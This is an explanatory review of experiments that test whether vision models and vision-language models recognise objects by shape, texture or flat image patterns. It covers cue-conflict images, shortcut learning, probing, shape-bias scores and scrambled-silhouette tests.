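# Tests of whether vision models use shape or texture

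## Shape, texture and what a test of 3D vision must separate

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes images as input and outputs information about them, such as the name of an object or the distance of every pixel from the camera. A vision-language model (VLM) takes text along with the image and answers in text. When either kind of model is right about an object, it may have inferred the object's geometry, or it may have used surface texture or some other pattern in the flat image that correlates with the right answer. On ordinary photographs both methods usually produce the same output, so researchers build special tests to tell them apart.

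### Shape, texture and flat patterns

A wicker basket's shape is its geometric structure. Its 2D shape is the outline and arrangement of parts visible in a photograph, such as a handle arching over a bowl. Its 3D shape is the full form of the hollow, curved solid, including the back and inside, which the camera may never see. Its texture is the weave. If the photograph were cut into stamp-sized pieces, most would still show wicker, but none would show the basket's overall shape.

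Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, draw roughly this line between shape and texture. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. Shape includes small distinctive parts as well as the silhouette, such as the details that distinguish an iPod from a comic book when both are roughly rectangles. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use similar definitions but count any fine surface detail as texture and treat colour as a separate cue. The border is a bit blurry under either definition, since one willow strand crossing another is a small piece of shape but becomes part of a texture when the crossing is repeated hundreds of times.

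A flat image pattern is any regularity of light and dark in a picture that a program could measure without reference to depth. For example, the basket's mouth makes an ellipse, and the basket tends to sit in the lower half of the frame because people put baskets on floors. Patterns like these can help a model a great deal. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tried to read depth out of several large image models, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The depth estimates from CLIP were blurry and seemed to follow rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". CLIP's estimates of which way surfaces face looked passable for rooms but were clearly wrong for single objects, which appear in many more poses than floors do.

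Texture can also carry information about 3D shape. Where the wall of the basket curves away from the camera, the weave looks finer and more squashed, a change called a texture gradient. People can judge the slant of a surface from a texture gradient alone, but they underestimate it. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reported only about 56% of the true slant for regular dot patterns. So a model that uses texture might still be doing geometry, if it uses the weave to estimate how the surface tilts rather than as a label for the object (wicker, therefore basket).

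### Why one image fits many shapes

Each pixel of a photograph records the light that arrived along one line of sight, so it gives a direction but no distance. In the simplest case, an orthographic image, the projection rays are parallel, and a point at position (*x*, *y*, *z*) lands at (*x*, *y*), losing its depth *z*. If every visible point of a basket moved forwards or backwards along its ray by any amount, the image would stay the same as long as each point kept its brightness and none blocked another. The same image could therefore show a normal basket, a basket greatly stretched along the line of sight, or a good print of a basket glued to a wall.

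Paint and light make things worse. Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, borrow an image from the vision scientists Adelson and Pentland: a workshop with three artists who must all reproduce the same picture. One paints it on a flat canvas. Another bends a surface until the shading comes out right, and the lighting specialist projects it with lamps. All of them can succeed, and so can any mixture of their methods. Barron and Malik's own program chooses among the possibilities by probability. It looks for the depth map *Z*, the surface paint *R* and the lighting *L* that

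maximise *P*(*R*) · *P*(*Z*) · *P*(*L*), subject to *I* = *R* + *S*(*Z*, *L*),

where *I* is the image (in logarithms, so that paint and shading add) and *S* is the shading that the lights would produce on that surface. The equation on the right has infinitely many solutions. All the choosing happens in the three probabilities, which encode assumptions about the world: surfaces tend to be smooth, paint tends to be uniform, light tends to be natural.

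Human eyes face the same shortage of information. Beers and Pizlo (2024), in *Monocular reconstruction of shapes of natural objects from orthographic and perspective images*, state that it is mathematically impossible for any observer to recover a unique 3D shape from one 2D image without imposing constraints. The candidates they discuss include right angles, compactness and symmetry. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* makes the same argument. *Information Is Where You Find It* sets out the standard reasoning, with examples such as the Ames room (a distorted room that looks ordinary from one peephole), but objects to it as a starting point for a theory of perception. That dispute is about how to describe seeing in natural surroundings, and it doesn't change the mathematics of projection for a model given only one still picture.

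So a model isn't cheating when it brings assumptions to an image, because it has to make some. But "floor pixels are close" is also an assumption, and often a true one, so testers have to check what the model can work out from an assumption, not just whether it makes one. By assuming that surfaces are smooth, a model can recover a surface and use it to predict what the object looks like from another side. The floor rule gives a guess about distance that is wrong when someone turns the camera upside down.

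### Shortcuts and control items

A shortcut is a strategy that gives right answers on a test without requiring the ability the tester wanted to measure. The term in this sense comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it slightly more narrowly as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change.

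In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of further test pictures from the same source could have shown which rule the network had learned, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that the researchers intended it to use shape.

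Something similar is true of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories that was supposed to measure object recognition. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that processes each photograph only in windows of 33 by 33 pixels. It scores every window separately and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the windows doesn't affect the answer. The correct category was among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers on a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The network uses more than texture, because a window that size can contain a finger or a beak, but it can't use overall shape and hardly seems to need it. The result doesn't prove that other networks work this way, but a good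 ImageNet score is no evidence that they don't.

Some invented numbers show the problem most clearly. Suppose a test has 100 items with two possible answers each. On 90 of them a simple texture rule gives the right answer, and on the other 10 it gives the wrong one. Here is how three models would do:

| Model | 90 items where texture and geometry agree | 10 items where they disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
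| Texture rule, no geometry | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Geometry, wrong one time in ten | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Geometry, never wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The top two models have the same total score but use different strategies. Only the 10 control items, on which the strategies give different answers, can distinguish them. A published score of 90 across all 100 items doesn't show how a model did on those 10.

Real benchmarks can be this lopsided. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined CV-Bench, an image question set that includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. In the 64 of these questions where one of the objects was books, the books were closer 60 times. A program that always picks the books would score 94% on those questions without using the image. It would fail only the other four, which serve as unplanned controls.

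Four control items are not many. Even with ten, a model that has a 50% chance of getting each item right will get seven or more right about one time in six, though it will get nine or more right only about one time in a hundred. Ten items are therefore enough to tell a pure texture rule from good geometry, but not enough to tell weak geometry from luck. Each control item also works only against a particular shortcut. Varying the sizes of the stars and moons would have exposed a network that counted white pixels, but not one that used position.

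### Three ways to put a question to a model

Researchers can run the same test on the same model in quite different ways, and the results mean different things.

In zero-shot testing, the simplest method, the tester shows the model an image, asks a question and records the answer, without training the model on the task. A good score means the model can already answer these items correctly, though it may do so with a shortcut learned from its original training data. A bad score doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information, because it may have that information internally but fail to use it in its answer.

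A linear probe tests for that information. The researcher freezes the model, feeds it images and records its features, the list of numbers *h* that some layer computes for each image. The researcher then trains a single-layer classifier, *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), to predict the property of interest from *h*, adjusting only *W* and *b*. Alain and Bengio called these classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and specified that they measure how well a linear boundary in the features separates the classes.

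In fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model's weights further on examples of the task, then tests the model on new examples.

Zhang and colleagues ran one 3D task all three ways, on a small VLM called Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each image showed two flat surfaces that met at a fold, like an open greeting card, with polka dots all over and no shading or outline to help. One of the questions was whether the fold pointed towards the viewer or away. Zero-shot, the model got about 50%, which is chance. A linear probe on its frozen visual features got 96%. After fine-tuning the model itself got 96.8%, and people get about 86%. Twelve more models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 among them, scored between 46% and 58% zero-shot. (Stronger models have come out since, and these scores may not carry over to them.)

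Taken alone, the zero-shot result suggests that the model is blind to the fold, while the fine-tuned result suggests that it is better than humans. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the geometry is present in the visual features and gets lost on the way to language. That seems right, but it leaves open how much geometry the features contain. In these images the dots near the fold are larger when it points towards the viewer and smaller when it points away, so a probe could reach 96% by picking up a flat pattern of dot sizes. The same experiment also tested the true tilt of the surfaces, which depends on the fold's direction and the width of the view as well as on the texture gradient. A linear readout of the features explained 83% of the variation in true tilt, against 99% for the angle that follows directly from the gradient. So the features contain more than the gradient, but the additional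 information is harder to read out.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the ways probes can mislead. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, in which case its score reflects the probe rather than the vision model. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does well there too, its success on the real labels means little. Linear probes tend to pass this check, while more complex ones tend to fail it. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the features may hold it in a form that no linear boundary can separate. El Banani and colleagues saw no reason why a network should store depth in linear form, so they used a larger probe that draws on several layers at once.

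The most important limit of a probe is that it can show that information is present in the features but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes experiments on language models in which researchers gave every training example the same value of a property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read it from the model's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the possibility that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and that no later step uses it.

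When VLMs make mistakes, the information they need may usually be present but unused. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs, and probed the models' features whenever the answer was wrong. They estimate that evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% to account for the probe's imperfections. Because probing alone can't show whether a model uses information, they also increased the models' attention to the object in question. This fixed errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had found none.

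Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. The fine-tuned model certainly uses what it has learned, but nobody knows what that is. El Banani and colleagues avoided fine-tuning because a good result could mean either that the model already represented 3D structure or only that its weights were a good starting point for learning. Training examples also usually come from the same source as the test, so they contain the same shortcuts. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as a benchmark of spatial reasoning, and its score rose by 20.4 points. When they repeated the comparison without showing the model the videos, the score still rose by 18.8 points. Success after fine-tuning shows that a model can learn the task from examples, but not how it does the task.

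All of this comes down to four questions to put to any test of shape or 3D vision:

1. What does the model actually see? This includes the wording of the question and any examples it trained on, as well as the image.
2. What would a model that uses geometry answer, item by item?
3. Which easier strategy, based on texture, flat patterns or the question alone, would give the same answers?
4. Did anyone run a control item, on which that easier strategy and geometry part ways, and report the score on it separately?

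## Pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model that goes by shape will answer "cat" and one that goes by texture will answer "elephant", so each picture tests which cue the model uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known set for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and used it to argue that standard image classifiers go by texture. Their score, shape bias, is now routinely reported for vision models, though researchers still disagree about what it measures.

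### The 2018 experiment

The standard image classifiers of the time were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image in layer after layer. Most researchers thought CNNs recognized objects by shape, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combining parts into cars. This didn't explain why CNNs could still classify pictures whose overall layout researchers had destroyed, or why they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but drop its texture.

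Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by showing people and four CNNs black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than the people, but they had been trained on photographs, not silhouettes, so the unfamiliar style could explain the gap. The researchers needed pictures that kept the statistics of natural images but combined one object's shape with another's texture.

They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories: five kinds of animal, such as cats and elephants, five kinds of vehicle, and six household objects, such as bottles and clocks. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no such distinctive surface, so for them they used photographs of many bottles side by side. All four networks classified every source picture correctly.

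To merge the pictures, the researchers used style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge published in 2016. It relies on a CNN that has already learned to classify images. Write *F*ᵢ(*p*) for the response of the network's filter *i* at position *p* in the image. The full set of responses, position by position, represents the content. For the style, the method throws position away and keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole picture:

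*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) · *F*ⱼ(*p*).

A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its *F* is close to the cat photograph's and its *G* is close to the elephant skin's. The resulting image has the cat's contours in their original positions and the elephant-skin texture across the whole frame.

The researchers paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories and made five images of each combination, 1,280 in all. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer and gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks choose among ImageNet's thousand categories, so the researchers mapped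 those onto the same 16.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ),

where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that name the shape and *n*ₜ the number that name the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, VGG-16 17.2%, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that most of the later studies also use, 22.1%. ResNet-50 gave one cat in elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a swan.

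Geirhos and colleagues attributed the networks' texture bias to their training data. To test this, they created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a different style-transfer method from the one behind the test images. Texture no longer predicted the category in these pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%. The repainting seems to have made local texture much less useful for classification. A network of the kind Brendel and Bethge built, limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels, had a top-five accuracy of 70% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

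### Shape information inside texture-biased networks

A network that labels a cat with elephant texture "elephant" may have no information about the cat's shape, or may have it and not use it. To test this, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used linear probes on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. They trained one probe to identify the shape category of a cue-conflict image and another to identify the texture category. Guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

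Just before ResNet-50's final pooling step, the probes classified texture with 80.9% accuracy and shape with 66.2%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they classified shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), even though AlexNet's answers favoured texture. Shape accuracy fell in the layers after that. So the networks had a good deal of shape information and lost some of it close to the output, much as the small VLM in Zhang and colleagues' experiment lost the direction of the fold. The probes could have used small contours as well as overall form, but small contours alone probably weren't enough, because a network confined to 17-pixel windows learned the shape labels less well than the texture labels.

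Hermann and colleagues also trained CNNs on images with conflicting shape and texture, labelled by one or the other. The clearest comparison used large letters built out of small copies of another letter, where the two tasks are equally solvable in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so from fewer examples. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a CNN from classifying by shape. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, hardly changed the shape bias of a network trained on ImageNet (20.2% against 23.2%).

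How the training photographs were cropped and altered mattered much more. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. This can remove most of an object's outline while keeping its texture. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of networks, Hermann and colleagues kept the random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2% without any paintings, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

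### Later models and the developmental visual diet

Making a network bigger has less effect on shape bias. Kim and colleagues tested one family of CNNs and measured shape biases of 23.7% with 18 layers, 22.2% with 50 and 29.4% with 152. Hermann and colleagues found that, among 16 strong ImageNet models, the more accurate ones tended to have higher shape bias, but all of these gains are small compared with the gap between models and humans.

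The largest rise comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected decades of measurements of how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast develop from birth to age 25, and degraded a network's training images to match. The images start out blurred, pale and without faint detail, as a baby would see them, and improve as the simulated age increases. The test images are always sharp.

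A ResNet-50 trained the ordinary way on ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions on the diet. The version tuned for recognition had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%, slightly better than the ordinary network's. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. Lu and colleagues chose these three settings from a larger search partly for their shape bias, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. But the search used a dataset less than a fifth of ecoset's size, and the scores held up on ecoset.

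Most of the effect came from contrast. Shape bias was 0.73 with only the contrast part of the diet, 0.41 with only the blur, and 0.44 with blur and colour together. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts in an image mostly come from the overall structure of objects, while faint ones mostly come from texture. Shape bias was lower when they shuffled the order of the stages.

This explanation suggests that the diet may only weaken the network's use of texture. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence against that from IllusionBench, a set of scenes whose elements are arranged to form an abstract shape. The shape-tuned network named the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, against 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted images. These are absolute scores, so weaker use of texture can't easily explain the whole rise. ChatGPT-4o scored 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%,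 though both models are now several generations old. The shape-tuned network's score is still low for a task that people find easy.

### Problems with the images and the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that names them on 80% and 20%. In Hermann and colleagues' tests, the standard ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%, for a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither cue, so they don't count towards the ratio.

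The ratio can also rise because a model gets worse at texture without getting better at shape. With Hermann and colleagues' best training recipe, correct shape answers more than tripled, to 38.3%, while texture answers halved, so the ratio didn't rise only because the model got worse at texture. But Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that three ways of raising shape bias, including training on repainted images, made little or no difference on a test that can be solved only from the arrangement of an object's parts.

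In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the skin covers the background as well as the cat, because style transfer matches texture statistics over the whole frame. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture, since a CNN adds up evidence from every part of the image and the cat's outline occupies only a few parts. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than with the style-transfer pictures. But the control also removes every contour inside the object and gives the outline a crisp edge, so the weaker bias can't be attributed entirely to the white background.

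The textures also contain shape. A "clock texture" is a photograph of many clocks, and style transfer can carry over recognisable dials, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to a small round shape with hands. Kim and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the categories that networks recognise well in cue-conflict images are also the ones they recognise well in pure edge drawings and silhouettes. Success on the shape cue correlated with success on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images is mostly local contour. Success on the texture cue also correlated with success on the shape drawings, which shouldn't happen if the two cues were separate.

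People have particular trouble recognizing the textures. In a follow-up, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and report texture, but the participants still mostly reported shapes. The original explanation was that people can't help seeing shape. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that these participants named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, so perhaps they often couldn't tell what it was. Kim and colleagues showed people sample pictures before asking them to label both cues, and accuracy was 78% for shape and 42% for texture. This difficulty with textures must account for some of the human score of 95.9%. Hermann and colleagues point out that the networks, by contrast, have an advantage with the textures, because style transfer builds them from the features of an ImageNet-trained CNN, the same kind of network being tested.

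The answer format has drawn two criticisms. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which Burgert and colleagues think may have biased them towards shape. The networks' answers are scored only on the test's categories, so if a network's first guess is "rabbit", which isn't one of them, and its second is "cat", it is credited with recognising the cat. Kim and colleagues found that with this restriction, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape on 20% of images rather than 4%, and the texture on 30% rather than 21%. The restriction inflates recognition a lot but barely changes the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50, which is just under 20% with one scoring method and 22% with the other. People also had only 16 choices, so the restriction at least keeps the comparison with them even.

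### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in ordinary photographs instead of combining one object's shape with another's texture. They reasoned that if a model depends on texture, its accuracy should fall when texture is suppressed. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each photograph. To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

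Twenty people took part, with the same brief exposures as in the 2018 experiment, but they chose from a list of written names instead of icons and could click "not clear". Each saw only one version of any photograph. The scores show how much of the accuracy on unaltered photographs remained:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
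| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50's accuracy held up fairly well when texture was removed but collapsed when the 6-by-6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half the probability. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the 28% to 36%, which doesn't change the conclusion. On the full ImageNet test, accuracy fell more from losing local shape than from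 losing texture in 88% of the thousand categories. The categories that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and guacamole.

The same method gave different results on other kinds of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost a lot of accuracy without texture, which makes sense because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Most networks trained on medical images lost a lot without colour. These results support the view that a network uses whatever features help it on its training images.

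The comparison between 80% and 28% is unfair because the filter removes texture less thoroughly than the shuffle removes shape. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by fine variation in brightness, and shape by how well the edges match those of the original. The filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. The network lost a fifth of its accuracy with about half the texture removed, but nobody knows how much it would lose with no texture at all. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce cues without eliminating them.

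Shuffling also removes more than shape. Burgert and colleagues' measures show texture completely intact after shuffling, but that result is almost automatic, because the formula caps the texture score at 1 and the cuts between pieces can only add fine detail. The images are 224 pixels wide, so each piece of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels across. A 33-pixel window, the size in Brendel and Bethge's network, fits inside one piece only about one time in fifty. A network that relies purely on local patterns would therefore encounter a cut in nearly every window. The damage might be mild where a cut joins two pieces of fur, since the window still contains mostly fur, but shuffling also puts fur next to grass and sky.

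The cuts themselves also hurt performance. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines onto photographs without moving any pieces. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone brought the basic ResNet-50 down to 54%, and full shuffling brought it down to 7%. With a 4-by-4 grid, it fell to 81% with the lines alone and 55% with shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 fell to 91% and 35% on the 8-by-8 grid. As Burgert and colleagues say, moving the pieces clearly has an effect beyond that of the lines. But a good part of the basic ResNet-50's drop looks like sensitivity to unfamiliar lines, the same sort of problem that made silhouettes hard to interpret in 2018.

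### Shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues also used pure shape and texture cues, but put each in its own picture. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten of the categories are easiest to recognise by shape, such as clocks, hourglasses and iPods, and ten by texture, such as strawberries, brain coral and cheetahs. For a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs away its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. The researchers then removed the failed images by hand.

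The scoring uses every category the model knows and gives partial credit. If the right answer is the model's top choice the image earns 1, if it comes second it earns 1/2, and if it comes hundredth it earns 1/100. The average over the *N* shape images is the model's shape sensitivity:

shape sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the right answer for image *i*. The texture images give a texture sensitivity in the same way. With two separate numbers, a model can be good at both or bad at both.

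Kim and colleagues showed REFINED-BIAS to 66 people and the 2018 cue-conflict images to another 22. People correctly identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in REFINED-BIAS. They also agreed with each other much more than people did on the cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the cue-conflict images. The high agreement on REFINED-BIAS is partly due to Kim and colleagues choosing distinctive categories, but 0.29 is still low for texture in a test that is supposed to present shape and texture as equally strong cues.

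Some of the models come out very differently under the two tests:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN limited to 9-pixel windows | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and repainted ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, mixed augmentation | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
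| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| CMT-B (convolution plus attention) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

Mixed augmentation means training on blended pairs of images or on images with parts blanked out. Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias in this table, yet it is worse than the standard network at naming shapes. The network trained with mixed augmentation is much better than the standard one at identifying both shapes and textures, but its shape bias is slightly lower. These real networks show the same problem as the invented example of 8% and 80%, which makes it hard to defend ranking models by shape bias.

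The network with 9-pixel windows is a useful check because it can't assemble an outline and, as expected, fails on shape. Training on repainted images did improve shape sensitivity, so Geirhos and colleagues were right that it teaches a network something about shape. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those with better ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so the results don't support the idea that a network must lose sensitivity to one to gain it for the other.

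REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues argue that it is valid because it finds a higher shape preference in networks whose training should produce one, but they decided beforehand which training should have this effect, and the pattern disappeared when they used less distinctive categories. The shape images are line drawings, which ImageNet networks rarely see, so a low shape score may again reflect an unfamiliar style. The test never makes a model choose between shape and texture. It measures shape sensitivity with clocks and hourglasses, and texture sensitivity with strawberries and coral, so the two scores describe what a model can recognise from one cue alone, not which cue it would follow when a photograph contains both.

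### What survives of the original claim

The basic finding is solid, since Hermann and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all measured shape biases between about 20% and 34% when they ran ordinary ResNet-50s on cue-conflict images. People also seem to rely less on fine detail than those networks did. They kept 76% of their accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%, and grid lines alone probably don't explain a gap that wide.

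The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper contradicts that of the 2018 paper, but part of the disagreement is over the word "inherent". Geirhos and colleagues had already concluded that the bias comes from ImageNet and not from the design of CNNs, and their network with a shape bias of 81% was a CNN. The more substantive disagreement is over what the small-scale information consists of. If a standard ResNet-50 mostly uses details a few dozen pixels wide, including both repeating patterns like fur and small parts like eyes and clock dials, it will classify the cat in elephant skin as an elephant, and its accuracy will also collapse when the pieces are small enough. Both papers' results fit this explanation, and neither paper shows that the details are mainly texture.

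The use of overall shape is harder to judge from this work. The 3-by-3 shuffle barely affected people's performance, because a piece 75 pixels wide can hold a whole dog's face, so a network's success on it is weak evidence that the network uses the full outline. None of these tests measures the use of 3D shape, since a cat's flat contour is enough for a "shape" answer. The 2018 claim was also about the CNNs of that year. Modern training alone took ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% on the 6-by-6 shuffle, and CLIP, at 76%, matched the human participants.

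## Images whose parts stay the same while the overall shape changes

A model that ignores texture doesn't necessarily use overall shape. It could recognise the black silhouette of an elephant by local shape, meaning bits of contour such as the curve of the trunk or the bluntness of a foot, wherever they appear in the image. Global 2D shape is how these parts are arranged, with the trunk at the front, the legs underneath and the tail behind. Psychologists call the use of this arrangement configural processing. Researchers test for it by keeping the parts of an image the same and changing their positions.

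### Scrambled silhouettes and sawtooth edges

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) first tested VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, on pictures with no useful texture. The right name was among the network's five best guesses for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 2 of 40 outline drawings. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". Straight edges are common on warplanes but absent from real bears, so the researchers suspected that the network was matching short stretches of contour and ignoring the overall shape.

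The test used six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. One version rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local edges. The other kept the global shape but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. A separate group of ten people viewed each version, seeing each picture for one second and writing down what they had seen.

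| | Parts scrambled | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| People, correct name | 28% | 92% |
| VGG-19, correct name in top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The network missed only one of the scrambled objects, the shirt, and its guesses for that one included "sweatshirt". For the objects with sawtooth edges, the correct name ranked 96th on average. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have access to local shape but not to global shape. The same group repeats the distinction in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*.

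Six pictures and one network are too few to support "none". Scrambling had some effect, since VGG-19 gave the correct label more than twice as much probability before the parts moved as after. The sawtooth result is also ambiguous, because the teeth add a new local pattern. The network often answered with curly-haired dogs, so the jagged edge may have outweighed shape information that the network had. Baker and colleagues warn that one cue can hide another in this way, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used probes to find shape information inside networks whose answers favoured texture.

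The human score of 28% is also a poor measure of how much people could recognise, because they sometimes recognised the parts and still didn't give the object's name. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, and everyone pointed out that the scrambled versions weren't real examples of the objects. These responses are good evidence that people care about how the parts are arranged.

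### Animals put back together wrongly

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in two along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The legs of the resulting "Frankenstein" face the wrong way, but nearly every stretch of contour is still there. The raw data, which Baker (2022) published as *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, also include a fragmented version of the animals, which should help separate the effect of cutting an animal up from the effect of reassembling it wrongly.

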